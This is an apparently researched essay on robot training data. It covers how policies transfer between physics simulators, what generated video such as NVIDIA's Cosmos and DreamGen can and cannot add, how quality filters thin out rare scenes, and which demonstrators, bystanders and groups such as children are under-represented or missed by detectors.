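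*PolySim* also shows that simulators with the same physics engine can behave differently. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, as *ComFree-Sim* (2026) notes. Yet policies transferred less successfully between them than between Isaac Sim and Genesis, where the success rates were 72.1% in one direction and 60.0% in the other. Lei and colleagues matched the friction settings, motor gains and time steps as closely as they could, so the remaining differences may come from the version of PhysX or the way each simulator applies its settings. Two makers who both say they train with PhysX may therefore have less in common than it seems.

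Lei and colleagues report that every policy they tried on a real G1, each trained in several simulators with randomized settings, worked without further training. They give no number of attempts or success rate, and they did not test a policy from a single simulator on the robot. The trial therefore shows that the method can produce a policy that works on a real robot, but not that it works better than training in a single simulator.

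### The theorem behind PolySim

*PolySim* also includes a theorem that a mixture of simulators has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any one of them. It starts from an upper bound on that gap, measured as the difference between the total reward a policy earns in simulation and in reality:

gap ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × L × Δ

Δ is the largest distance, over all situations and actions, between what the simulator predicts for the next moment and what actually happens. L measures how sharply the expected reward changes with the robot's situation, and γ is the weight given to rewards one step later. If γ is 0.99, the first factor is 99, so small errors in each step can add up to a large loss.

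The proof assumes that reality lies closer to some mixture of the simulators than to any one of them. Whether this is true depends on how the simulators err. Suppose a push moves a real box 3 cm, while one simulator predicts 2 cm and another 4 cm. The mixture in the theorem picks one of these predictions at random, so it is wrong by 1 cm every time, just like each simulator on its own. Averaging the predictions would give the right answer, but the mixture doesn't average them.

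Mixing simulators can still help if they err in different situations. Suppose one simulator is wrong by 4 cm for boxes and exact for cups, and the other is the reverse. Each has a worst error of 4 cm, but an even mixture is wrong by only 2 cm on average for either object. If both simulators make the same error, such as leaving the damper out of a drawer, mixing them leaves that error unchanged.

A smaller upper bound does not by itself mean a smaller gap. To show that the gap is smaller, the proof also needs the best single simulator's gap to be close to its bound, which it justifies only briefly. The proof also uses the best possible mixture, which developers cannot identify without already knowing how reality behaves.

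### What developers copy along with the engine

Developers usually load an existing file that describes the robot's shape, masses and joint limits, and often reuse reward functions and randomization ranges from earlier projects. *Isaac Lab*, NVIDIA's paper on its training framework, lists motor models and randomization tools among the framework's built-in features. An error in any of these can spread even between developers who use different physics engines.

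Research on robot hands relies on very few robot models. Abuelsamen found that four hands account for almost every experiment in the 113 papers surveyed, and 35 of the papers use one of them, the Allegro. Only seven of the 15 simulators in the survey come with a hand model, and six of those models represent real hands, either the Allegro or the Shadow Hand. If a model file lists the wrong mass for a finger, every laboratory that uses the file without checking it will train with that mass. Abuelsamen proposes standard tests of the masses, joint limits and collision shapes in these files.

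Training in several simulators does not remove errors in a robot description that they all share. *PolySim* converts one description of the G1 for all of its simulators, so a wrong mass in that description would affect them all.

Reward functions spread mistakes differently. OpenAI's early work on turning a cube in a robot hand counted the cube as correctly positioned within 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees, of the target. Later projects kept this tolerance or tightened it. Training a policy to the original tolerance does little to make it more precise than that, and the extra precision would matter if the hand had to fit a key into a lock.

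Rewards can also discourage a policy from exploiting the physics engine's errors. In its simulated assembly tasks, NVIDIA reduces the reward as the overlap between parts approaches a millimetre. If a developer copies a reward that lacks this penalty, the policy may learn to fit parts together by pushing them through each other.

For their comparison, Lei and colleagues took the motions, training settings and randomization ranges from ASAP, an earlier humanoid project. Reusing settings makes experiments easier to compare, but it also copies the limits of the original ranges. For example, if a laboratory borrows a friction range suited to dry objects, its policy will not practise with a wet glass, whichever physics engine it trains in.

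### Reasons to expect fewer shared failures

Makers can calibrate a simulator to their own robots by adjusting masses, friction and delays until the simulated movements match the real ones. Lei and colleagues point out that this often requires a lot of robot data and leaves the engine's equations unchanged. Calibration may still be enough for a particular job. If a robot always pushes boxes in the same direction, a friction coefficient fitted to that direction will work, even if the engine is wrong about friction in other directions.

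Many policies also transfer to real robots. Aljalbout and colleagues cite drones that trained in simulation and outflew human racing champions. Simulator errors matter less for some tasks, such as walking on flat ground. In Le Lidec and colleagues' tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the choice of contact model hardly changed its speed on flat ground, though some models gave different results on rough, slippery terrain.

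Isaac Lab's *Newton Physics Integration* reports that its developers moved trained policies from Newton to PhysX and back, and ran a walking policy trained in Newton on a real G1. The passage describing these tests gives no success rates. The transfers may have gone better than *PolySim*'s because the motions were easier. A successful transfer shows that the engine's errors didn't matter much for that task, but they may still matter for another, such as gripping a wet glass.

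Developers can avoid some errors by withholding from the policy information that the simulator represents badly. One method in Abuelsamen's survey rotates objects in an Allegro hand using 16 touch sensors that detect only whether there is contact. The policy never receives simulated force readings, so it cannot learn to depend on them. It worked on the real hand without further training.

Simulated physics is also becoming less important in research on robot hands. In Abuelsamen's survey, 22 of the 34 papers from 2025 and 8 of the 13 from 2026 used human demonstrations for training. Recordings of real grasps reflect real friction, though they may leave out other information.

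The evidence that physics engine errors cause real failures is also often weak. Abuelsamen found that most writing on the sim-to-real gap in robot hands names causes without measuring them. If a robot drops a cup because its camera was slightly out of place, its developers may blame the contact model instead.

### Does Newton add variety?

Many developers may stay with PhysX even though Isaac Lab 3.0 now lets them choose Newton. PhysX is still the default, according to Isaac Lab's *Multi-Backend Architecture*, and *Physics Backends*, also from Isaac Lab, describes it as the reference for how the other engines should behave.

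For robots made of rigid parts, choosing Newton in Isaac Lab usually means choosing MuJoCo's physics, although Newton also has a solver for difficult contacts and others suited to cloth. The integration comes with MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* calls MuJoCo Warp "the main Newton solver". Newton keeps MuJoCo's default settings except for the method of updating speeds and positions. According to NVIDIA's *Release notes*, Isaac Sim now includes Newton together with MuJoCo and MuJoCo Warp.

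Whether Newton increases variety depends on how many developers switch. Suppose 80% of developers use PhysX and 20% use MuJoCo. The probability that two developers chosen at random use the same physics is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If half of the PhysX users move to Newton's MuJoCo solver, the probability falls to 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. If all of them move, it rises to 100%. In this example, there is less variety than before the switch if more than three-quarters of the PhysX users move.

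A widespread switch would also weaken a useful check. Lei and colleagues could use MuJoCo to expose errors their policies had learned in PhysX. A policy trained with Newton's MuJoCo solver might pass that test because training and test share the same error.

None of these experiments shows real robots from two makers failing because of the same simulator error. *PolySim* comes closest to showing that policies inherit errors, but it compares policies for one robot model, and its failures occurred in simulation. Researchers could test this on real robots by training policies for two makers' arms in MuJoCo, once with the friction pyramid and once with the elliptic cone, and then having the arms push the same plate in different directions. If both arms misjudged diagonal pushes only after training with the pyramid, the engine would be the cause.

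## Can generated data fill gaps in the data it is made from?

Generated data can teach a robot things its operators never demonstrated. In one set of tests, operators had recorded a humanoid doing only pick-and-place tasks. After training on generated video, it scored 43% on average on 14 new kinds of task, such as ironing and vacuuming, compared with 11% without that training. But generators learn from recordings and simulators that also have gaps. The action data behind NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, for example, show how robots and hands move but not how hard they push.

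Which gaps a generator can fill depends on how it works. Developers mainly compute new demonstrations in a simulator from a few recorded ones, make simulated video look real, or generate video of a robot from a prompt.

### Multiplying demonstrations in a simulator

MimicGen, which Mandlekar and colleagues published in 2023, turns a few demonstrations into thousands. An operator first performs the task several times on a simulated robot. Software cuts each demonstration into segments that each concern one object, such as grasping a mug and then setting it on a shelf. It then moves the mug and the shelf to new positions and shifts each segment to match. Let O be the mug's original pose (its position and orientation), O′ its new pose, and G a recorded pose of the gripper, all written as transformation matrices. The gripper's new pose is

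G′ = O′O⁻¹G

The gripper therefore follows the same path relative to the mug as in the original demonstration. If the mug moves 20 cm to the left without turning, the whole grasp does too. The software links the segments with interpolated movements, runs the motion in the simulator, and keeps it only if the task succeeds. NVIDIA's researchers later extended the method to two-armed robots with hands (DexMimicGen) and replaced the interpolated links with planned ones (SkillMimicGen).

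MimicGen changes where objects are but not how the robot handles them. If the operator always grasped the mug by the rim, the robot will do the same in all ten thousand new demonstrations. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *DreamGen* that simulated data of this kind are limited to what a planner or a blend of human demonstrations can produce, and that liquids and jointed objects are hard to simulate. Keeping only successes also removes failed attempts, which are already scarce in most robot datasets.

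### Repainting simulated video

A Cosmos transfer model makes simulated video look real. The developer runs a scene in the simulator and extracts a map of each frame, such as its edges, depths or object outlines. The model receives these maps with a written description, such as "a cluttered kitchen at dusk", and generates realistic frames that match them. The robot's commands come unchanged from the simulator. NVIDIA uses the method to vary the surroundings, lighting, colours and textures in video of the robot motions it generates in simulation.

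The motion, the contacts and the layout stay the same. A simulated drawer without a damper will slide the same way in a thousand different kitchens. Materials change only in appearance. If a developer turns a simulated cup into a glass one, the simulator still supplies perfect depth readings, whereas a real depth camera would lose some of them.

The repainted objects may also be slightly out of place. *Cosmos 3* reports a test in which the model received the outlines of the objects in a video. The outlines extracted from its output overlapped with the originals by 0.71 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the mismatch comes from the software that extracts the outlines. But if the rim of a repainted cup is a centimetre from where the simulator placed it, the policy learns to reach for the wrong spot.

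In November 2026, NVIDIA released a version of Cosmos that repaints the scene while the simulation runs. O'Shei (2026), in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, contrasts it with another new model, which predicts a two-armed robot's camera images directly from 59 joint values. O'Shei considers repainting far more reliable for checking policies, because small errors in direct prediction compound from frame to frame. However, the repainted video inherits the physics engine's errors about contact and friction.

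### Generating video from a prompt

DreamGen, on which NVIDIA based its GR00T-Dreams tools, needs no simulator. Jang and colleagues start with a video generator, usually WAN 2.1, that was trained on internet video. They fine-tune it on recordings of the robot they want to train, adjusting only a small set of added weights so that it keeps most of what it learned earlier. They then photograph a scene and give the model the photograph with an instruction such as "water the flowers", and it generates a video of the robot doing so.

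The generated video contains no commands, so an inverse dynamics model infers them by taking two frames and predicting the robot's movements between them. The policy trains on the generated images, the instruction and the inferred movements. The video also contains no joint readings, so Jang and colleagues use zeros in their place.

The video generator and the inverse dynamics model normally learn from the same robot recordings. If those recordings never show the robot twisting a lid, the generator may generate the twist inaccurately and the inverse dynamics model may mislabel it. The inverse dynamics model is therefore not an independent check on the generator. Gaps in DROID, Khazatsky and colleagues' dataset, could spread the same way, because NVIDIA has converted its recordings for training policies, inverse dynamics models, and models that predict the effects of actions.

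| Method | What it varies | What it holds fixed | Where the actions come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MimicGen | Object positions | Handling of each object, physics engine, 3D models | Shifted human demonstrations |
| Cosmos transfer | Lighting, textures, colours, surroundings | Motion, contact, layout | The simulator |
| DreamGen | Tasks, movements, scenes | The robot's body, the photographed starting scene | Inferred from the video |

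### What Cosmos 3 learned from

NVIDIA pretrained Cosmos 3's video generator on 767 million images and 347.7 million video clips. It then added 61,300 hours of video paired with actions.

| Action data | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric video of hands, from one proprietary dataset | 41,300 | 67.4% |
| Driving, from NVIDIA's own logs | 10,000 | 16.3% |
| Robots, from open datasets | 5,400 | 8.7% |
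| Camera movement, estimated from pretraining videos | 4,600 | 7.5% |

AgiBot's robots supply 4,370 of the robot hours, or 81%. Recordings of Franka arms, including DROID, total 442 hours. Fractal, the dataset behind Google's RT-1 policy, supplies 351 hours and Bridge supplies 100. Most of what Cosmos 3 learned about robots in action therefore comes from one company's machines, working largely in the company's replica homes and shops. AgiBot's hours cover only 338 of the 90,400 tasks NVIDIA counts in the robot data.

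NVIDIA kept failed robot attempts, which other developers usually discard, so that the model could learn what happens when an action goes wrong. But when it later trained a robot policy from Cosmos 3 on DROID, it removed the failures.

NVIDIA describes the pretraining videos as "long-tailed", meaning that a few kinds of scene are very common and many others are rare. The rare ones include robots, warehouses and unusual driving situations, and NVIDIA reports that the model often handles their physics poorly. To compensate, NVIDIA added five simulated datasets, with about a million clips in total, covering colliding objects, robots, driving, warehouses and people.

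The main text of *Cosmos 3* mentions deformable materials and fluids, but the ten families of scenes listed in its appendix all use rigid bodies. They include dominoes, bowling, billiards and falling objects. A robot can learn little from these scenes about folding a towel or carrying a full cup.

To show that the simulated clips add something new, NVIDIA compared both them and other pretraining clips with the nearest groups of pretraining videos, using a model that gives similar videos similar vectors. The average similarity was 0.80 for the other pretraining clips but only 0.59 for the colliding objects and 0.63 for the simulated robots. NVIDIA concludes that the simulated data cover parts of the long tail that web video largely misses. But a rendered copy of a common scene might also score low just because it looks rendered.

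Simulated scenes also reuse a limited stock of 3D models. The 264,000 driving clips use nine maps, ten categories of vehicle and three pedestrian animations. About a third of the clips belong to scenario types that involve pedestrians, or nearly 30,000 clips per animation. Indoor scenes from the SceneSmith collection appear in both the humanoid robot clips and the synthetic human dataset. Robot makers can share such models too, because Isaac Lab 3.0 lets developers build training environments from ready-made assets, according to Docca. Two makers could therefore train on the same 3D model of a drawer even if they use different physics engines.

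### From simulator to world model and back

The simulated clips link NVIDIA's simulator to policies that never train in it. PhysX computes the motion of colliding objects in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA trains Cosmos 3 on the resulting video, and developers use Cosmos to generate training data or as the starting point for a policy. Cosmos 3's training data also includes clips from MimicGen. *Cosmos 3* gives conflicting counts for the simulated robot dataset, but its breakdown attributes about 80,000 clips to MimicGen and another 23,000 to DreamZero, a policy itself built on a video model.

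Data also flow in the other direction. Finding the boundaries between a demonstration's segments is a bottleneck for MimicGen, so NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3's image and text interpreter to do it. The interpreter also learned to recognise traffic collisions partly from simulated clips that an earlier Cosmos transfer model had altered. Docca describes a tool that converts video of people into simulated robot demonstrations, and GRAIL, a project that uses world models to produce 3D objects and scenes for simulators. *Wh0* (2026) proposes using world models to generate egocentric hand video, the largest part of Cosmos 3's action data.

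An error in the physics engine could pass along this chain. PhysX ignores the setting for rolling friction, and several of the ten scene families involve rolling objects. NVIDIA's description of the dataset lists each object's sliding friction and bounciness, but no rolling friction. Unless NVIDIA slowed the balls in some other way, they will roll too far. Nobody appears to have checked whether Cosmos 3 predicts rolling correctly. It may, because it has also learned from hundreds of millions of other clips, many of which presumably show real objects rolling to a stop.

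A simple model shows when such errors build up. Suppose each generator's output adds a new error e, always in the same direction. A share s of the next generator's evidence comes from that output, and the rest comes from accurate recordings. If the next generator averages its evidence and the current one has error b, then

next error = s(b + e)

and over many rounds the error settles at se/(1 − s). If half the evidence is generated, the error settles at e. If 90% is generated, it settles at 9e. If all of it is generated, the error keeps growing. Even a modest supply of real video can therefore keep errors about visible motion small. It is much less help with friction, mass or force, which video shows only indirectly.

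### Measured gains from generated data

Jang and colleagues tested DreamGen on three kinds of real robot. In the first three rows of the table, the baseline policy trained on a few real demonstrations of each task, usually 10 to 13, and the other policy trained on those demonstrations plus generated video. In the last two rows, the baseline trained on 2,885 pick-and-place recordings, and the other policy trained only on generated video.

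| Test | Baseline | With generated video |
|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, 4 practised tasks | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm, 3 practised tasks | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100 arm, 2 practised tasks | 21% | 45.5% |
| GR1, 14 new behaviours | 11.2% | 43.2% |
| GR1, 13 tasks in new places | 0% | 28.5% |

These are the developers' own tests, and some of the scores include partial credit. For example, a robot could earn half a point in the water-pouring task for picking up the bottle, which explains much of the baseline's 11.2%. The averages also cover a wide range of results, from 95% at watering flowers and 90% at hitting a keyboard to 20% at ironing a shirt and 10% at closing a lunchbox.

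Diffusion Policy, π0 and GR00T N1 all improved when trained on the generated videos, and GR00T N1 improved most. This makes the method useful to many developers, but different policies trained on the same videos would also share any errors in them.

In simulated kitchens, each doubling of the number of generated video clips raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A policy trained only on generated clips succeeded in 20.6% of attempts across 24 tasks. Generating 240,000 samples took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per sample.

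The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. When NVIDIA added all five simulated datasets to a version of Cosmos 3, its overall score on a test of generated video rose only from 79.67 to 79.77. The synthetic human dataset raised the score for robot scenes by 1.23 points, while the simulated robot clips raised that score by only 0.23. One would expect the robot clips to help more if they were filling specific gaps. NVIDIA gives no results from repeated training runs, so many of these differences could be chance.

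A robot policy built on Cosmos 3 improved much more. NVIDIA trained two versions of the model on DROID, one from before and one from after the stage that introduced the action data and the simulated clips. On 120 simulated tasks with standard instructions, the earlier version succeeded in 28.1% of attempts and the later one in 36.8%. But that stage also added egocentric video and real robot recordings, so it's unclear how much the simulated clips contributed.

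Researchers outside NVIDIA have measured benefits from more limited changes. For example, Xing and colleagues redrew training images from a second viewpoint, and Ji and colleagues edited different robots into existing videos. Both methods left the objects and their physics unchanged.

### Physical errors in generated video

Generated video can look convincing and still show the wrong motion. Physics-IQ, a test by Motamed and colleagues, measures this by comparing a model's predictions with footage of real events. Its 396 scenes cover solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. The score depends on how closely the prediction matches the footage in where, when and how much things move, and 100 is the level of agreement between two real recordings of the same event.

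NVIDIA ran the test on Cosmos 3. The largest model scored 43.8 starting from a single image and 59.7 starting from three seconds of video. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a still image doesn't show how fast a ball is moving. When NVIDIA generated several videos and used another model to choose the best, the scores rose to 48.9 and 63.4. These were the best results in NVIDIA's comparison, but the predictions were still much further from the real recordings than the recordings were from each other.

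Another test covers contact more directly. Reviewers watched generated first-person videos of hands performing tasks and judged whether each followed its instruction and whether its physics was plausible, including contact, object motion and hand anatomy. *Cosmos 3* reports only the average of the two pass rates, 71.9%, so the physics rate could be anywhere from 43.8% to 100%.

The published scores don't measure object permanence separately either. Two of the ten families of simulated scenes include objects that pass behind obstacles, so that the model can learn that hidden objects still exist. NVIDIA did not report how often objects vanish or change in Cosmos 3's videos, with or without those scenes in the training data.

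NVIDIA evaluated videos of robots mainly by how closely the pixels matched. The model received an image from DROID and 16 robot actions, and predicted the next 16 frames. Its best score was 26.0 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5% of the full brightness range. This score barely measures whether the model predicts contact correctly. If a spoon slips a centimetre in the gripper, only a small part of the image changes, but the robot may drop the spoon.

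Such errors can teach a policy wrong actions. Suppose a generated video shows a cup rising although the fingers never quite touch it. The inverse dynamics model will label the arm's movement as usual, and the policy will learn to lift a cup with a loose grip. Jang and colleagues checked the quality of some inferred actions by replaying them in a simulated copy of their humanoid. A replay would reveal this mistake only if the simulation included the cup and modeled contact accurately.

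### Can a generator add anything its sources lacked?

There is a mathematical argument that it cannot. Let W be a fact about the world, such as how strongly a drawer's damper resists. Let S be everything that went into the generator, and G its output. The output can depend on W only through S, so by a standard result called the data-processing inequality,

I(W; G) ≤ I(W; S)

where I is again mutual information. Generated data cannot tell us more about the damper than the sources did.

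This is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to, because S includes everything that went into the generator, and the policy might otherwise have learned from only a small part of it. DreamGen's robot recordings contained no ironing, but its video generator had probably been trained on internet video of people ironing. The generator combined that knowledge with recordings of the robot's body, and both were necessary. In Jang and colleagues' tests, three of the four video generators scored close to zero at following robot instructions before fine-tuning.

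The inequality also doesn't limit how well a policy uses the information it receives. Suppose one task always appears in a bright kitchen and another in a dark one, with equal numbers of clips. The lighting then gives one bit of information about the task, so a policy can identify the task from the lighting and ignore the instruction. If a transfer model gives half the clips a randomly chosen kitchen, this information falls to 0.19 bits, and if it does so for all the clips, to zero. The developer supplies the missing knowledge that lighting should not determine the task, without the generator learning anything new about kitchens.

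Carelessly mixing generated and real clips can create a new shortcut. Clips made with DreamGen have zeros in place of joint readings, so a policy can easily distinguish them from real recordings. If a developer used generated clips only for watering flowers and real ones only for picking up cups, the policy could identify the task from the zeros. Jang and colleagues avoided this by mixing real and generated clips of the same tasks, or by using generated clips alone.

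The argument is strongest for forces. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation* argues that a policy built on a video model starts with prior knowledge of physics and can learn what happens to a mug when the gripper closes. Video does show whether the mug moves. But Cosmos 3 represents a robot's actions as changes in the position and orientation of its camera and grippers, together with how far each gripper is open. If T is a gripper's pose, the action at time t is

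ΔT(t) = T(t − 1)⁻¹ T(t)

A gripper pulling hard on a jammed drawer and a gripper resting on the handle both stay still. They produce the same ΔT, so the model cannot learn the difference from the actions. The images might contain hints, such as a bending handle. NVIDIA chose this representation so that different robots could share one format, but it leaves out the joint torques that DROID recorded.

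Generated data may cover some rare events better than others. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) credits Cosmos with extending training data to rare events and complex interactions. NVIDIA's *Build Training-Ready Physical AI Datasets with Two Prompts in NVIDIA Cosmos* (2026) demonstrates this by turning a single image of a warehouse into labelled videos of people falling. The pretraining videos probably include many falls, so the generator can plausibly place one in a new warehouse. It has no such basis for an event that no source recorded, such as how a newly designed latch gives way, though its video may look just as realistic. The developer also has to know what to ask for, and someone who has never thought about soft-close drawers won't request any.

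### What quality filters remove

Developers filter both the videos a generator is trained on and the ones it produces. This removes defects, but it can also make unusual scenes rarer. Suppose 2% of clips show something unusual, and an automatic filter keeps 80% of ordinary clips but only 40% of unusual ones. The unusual share falls to about 1%. A second filter with the same bias reduces it to about 0.5%.

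NVIDIA used an AI judge to score each example in the image and text data for Cosmos 3 from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and correctness. Requiring at least 2 on every measure kept 78% of the examples, while requiring 5 kept 46%. The stricter rule removed some categories far more than others, especially examples in which the model had to locate an object from a description. NVIDIA therefore used the lenient rule for pretraining and the strict one for later fine-tuning. Examples in the heavily cut categories may simply have contained more mistakes.

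The video filters are a greater concern for robots. They score clips for visual appeal and technical quality, and NVIDIA applied stricter limits in the later stage of training. Footage shot in a dim cellar or through a smeared lens could score badly, even though robots will encounter both conditions. NVIDIA partly offset this by adding videos of difficult subjects, such as fast motion and fine handling of objects, which made up 10.1% of the real video in that stage. NVIDIA didn't report which settings the filters removed most often.

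Automatic judges also miss errors. Human ratings of several video generators spanned about 10 points, compared with about 4 on a similar automatic test. Jang and colleagues warn that their automatic judges sometimes hallucinate, especially about physical realism. One judge had not been trained on videos with several camera views or on varied robot settings, so the team averaged its scores with those of a more general model.

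A model that judges generated videos may share the generator's blind spots. One part of Cosmos 3 interprets images and text. NVIDIA trained it to assess whether generated videos are physically plausible, and also used its weights as the starting point for the video generator. If a developer used this part to filter the generator's output, both could make the same mistake about how a wet glass slips. People could check for shared mistakes by reviewing random samples of the clips it accepted and the clips it rejected.

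## Which people and homes are missing from the training data?

A synthetic data generator can fill a gap only if its sources contain something similar, so it matters whom developers have recorded and where. People contribute to robot training data as demonstrators, bystanders and residents, and a gap in each group leads to a different mistake. Demonstrators perform the movements that a policy copies. If they all do a task the same way, the robot may have no alternative when that way doesn't work. Bystanders are the people a robot has to notice and avoid, and a policy trained on too few of them may overlook someone or respond badly. Residents supply the rooms and belongings in the data, and a robot may fail to recognise or handle things from homes unlike theirs.

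### Whose movements robots copy

*Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) reports that the egocentric datasets of the 2010s relied largely on graduate students. DROID also relied on students, at least in Montréal, where Khazatsky and colleagues recruited operators from the Université de Montréal and the AI institute Mila and recorded coffee-making in Mila's kitchen. DROID's 50 operators contributed an average of about 1,500 successful episodes each. The main text of the DROID paper doesn't give the operators' ages, disabilities or dominant hands. But the data include an operator ID for each episode, so researchers could at least measure how much individual habits differ.

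An operator's body matters little in DROID because everyone steered the same arm with the same controllers, but a policy trained on egocentric video learns from the camera wearer's own hands.

Grauman and colleagues set out to film a wider range of people. Ego4D contains 3,670 hours of video from 931 camera wearers in 74 locations across nine countries. The wearers included bakers, carpenters and mechanics, but most lived in cities or college towns. Among the 64% of participants with demographic information, 45% were women and 96 people, about one in six, were over 50. To decide which activities to cover, the researchers consulted an American government survey of how people spend their time, which may not describe daily life in the other eight countries well. *Ego-Exo4D* (2023), a later dataset of skilled activities, recorded people aged 18 to 74 in 13 cities, of whom 37% identified as female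 and 60% as male.

Newer datasets are much larger but often include less information about the people in them. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* contains 100,405 hours of factory work. At an average of 7.06 hours per worker, that is about 14,200 people, but the metadata identifies them only by factory and worker number. Reka (2026) pays people to film housework in their own homes with a head-mounted phone. Its dataset, RekaDaily-10k, lists the country for each captioned clip but not the wearer's age, disability or dominant hand.

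| Dataset | Hours | People recorded | Information about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 50 | Institutions; students at one site |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 | Age, gender, occupation and country, for 64% |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | About 14,200 | Factory and worker numbers |
| RekaDaily-10k | 10,865 | Not stated | Country |

Recording more people makes a dataset more likely to include someone from a small group. If the group makes up a share p of the population and a project recruits n people at random, the probability that it recruits no one from the group is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of people use a wheelchair, a project that recruited as many people as DROID (50 operators) would have a 61% chance of including no wheelchair users, while one that recruited as many as Ego4D (931 wearers) would have less than a 0.01% chance. But DROID and Ego4D did not recruit at random, and recording more people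 doesn't help if they all come from a place where the group is absent, such as a factory that employs no wheelchair users.

### How a demonstrator's body can affect the robot

Handedness is the simplest case. A policy trained mostly on video of right-handed people may reach awkwardly when a wall blocks the right side of a sink. Developers can mirror the video to get left-handed demonstrations, but this also mirrors the objects. In a mirrored video of someone opening a jar, the lid unscrews clockwise, but turning a real lid clockwise would tighten it.

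Hand size can cause an error when developers estimate a hand's position from a single camera, the kind Build AI uses. A small hand nearby and a large hand further away look the same size in the image. If the software assumes a standard hand length,

estimated distance = true distance × (assumed length / true length).

If the software assumes a hand is 18 cm long, it will estimate that a 16 cm hand held 40 cm from the camera is 45 cm away, so the recorded motion will be 5 cm too far away. Better software also estimates hand size, and a second camera removes most of the ambiguity between size and distance. But if a workforce has smaller hands than the software assumes, the errors all go in the same direction, and more footage will not average them out.

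Filters can also remove recordings of unusual movements. In *HumanNet*, Deng and Zhou (2026) describe a collection of one million hours of human video from the web, existing datasets and their own recordings. They mark a clip as ready for robots only if software can fit the person's movements to a standard humanoid skeleton with an error below 15 mm and usable results in more than 60% of frames. This filter could exclude someone with an amputated arm, whose movements may fit the skeleton badly. Deng and Zhou don't report whose movements fail the test.

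Humanoids also learn from motion capture, which tracks a performer's joints with cameras or sensors. AMASS, a widely used collection from 2019, combines about 40 hours of recordings from more than 300 people, while LAFAN1, from the game company Ubisoft, has only five performers. Developers fit the movements to the robot's proportions, which removes differences in body size but keeps the performer's way of moving. The narrow range of performers probably does little harm to a humanoid's own walking, since the robot doesn't need to walk like an older person. It would matter much more if developers used the same recordings to predict how people near the robot will move.

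A robot may also copy habits that don't suit the person it works for. If every demonstrator puts clean mugs on a shelf at standing height, the robot may put them there for a wheelchair user who cannot reach them. A test that counts mugs put away would score this as a success.

### Why bystanders are missing

Developers often leave bystanders out deliberately. DROID's software was designed to help keep the operator out of view. Reka tells its collectors to keep other adults out of frame unless they agree to be filmed. If a clip still shows someone identifiable who did not take part, a reviewer anonymises that part of the image or drops the clip. In Ego4D, only 612 of the 3,670 hours come from participants who agreed to leave their faces unblurred.

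These are sensible privacy rules, but they create similar gaps in datasets that have no footage in common.

Simulated people avoid the privacy problem. NVIDIA's *SDG-SynHuman Preview* (2026) contains 5,841 hours of video for training Cosmos, with 4,050 digital people performing 8,184 animations in 198 indoor and 200 outdoor environments. Each of the 236,937 clips shows one to nine people, so each digital person appears in at least 58 clips on average. The animations are far more varied than those in the simulated driving clips for Cosmos 3, which have only three for pedestrians.

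NVIDIA breaks down the clips by camera movement, down to the 2.77% filmed from overhead, but doesn't break down the digital people by age, skin tone, disability or use of mobility aids. Some may well be children or wheelchair users. Each clip comes with a list of the digital people and motions in it, so outsiders may be able to count them. NVIDIA also advises developers to test models trained on the dataset with representative real-world data before using them in products.

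### Which people detectors miss

Most measurements of which people detection systems miss come from research on cars. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images from four datasets. They labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender and used existing labels for skin tone. The table gives the share of people missed, averaged across the eight detectors, using figures from the revised version of the study.

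| Group | Missed | Comparison group | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.89% | Adults | 23.75% |
| Children at night | 63.20% | Adults at night | 37.72% |
| Women | 21.52% | Men | 20.32% |
| Women at night | 36.57% | Men at night | 33.20% |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.71% | Lighter-skinned people | 30.15% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. The gap was large, and it was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. However, only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, and the dataset filmed entirely at night included only 68 children.

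The evidence on skin tone is mixed. The first version of one study, covered in Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions*, reported that detectors were 7.52% better at finding light-skinned people, but the revised version found no significant difference on average. Other audits do report a gap. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) states that person detectors of the kind used in social robots are more likely to miss children, women and darker-skinned people.

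More accurate detectors did not close the gap for children. Cascade RCNN missed 5.12% of adults but 26.57% of children, and Faster RCNN missed 5.24% and 26.06%. The share of children around a robot therefore affects how often both detectors miss the same person. If their misses are independent within each age group, this would happen 0.46% of the time with as few children as in the street images, and 3.6% of the time in a home where half the people are children. If their misses were independent across everyone in that home, the figure would be 2.5%.

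These rates may not apply to a kitchen robot. Li and colleagues suspect that detectors miss children partly because children take up less of the image. That would be hard for any detector, so the misses don't necessarily reflect a gap in the data. A child standing next to a robot fills much more of the frame. Many robots also have safeguards that don't depend on recognising a person, such as limits on force or a laser scanner that stops the machine for any obstacle.

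Furniture often hides people's legs indoors. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities and found that hiding the lower body raised the miss rate more than hiding the head or upper body. For one detector, ALFNet, a hidden hip raised the rate by more than 20 percentage points and a hidden eye by about 5, at two middle settings of its confidence threshold. Detectors also more often missed people who were side-on or had their legs together. Someone sitting behind a table could therefore be harder to detect, but I am inferring this from data on pedestrians in the street.

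### Wheelchairs and canes

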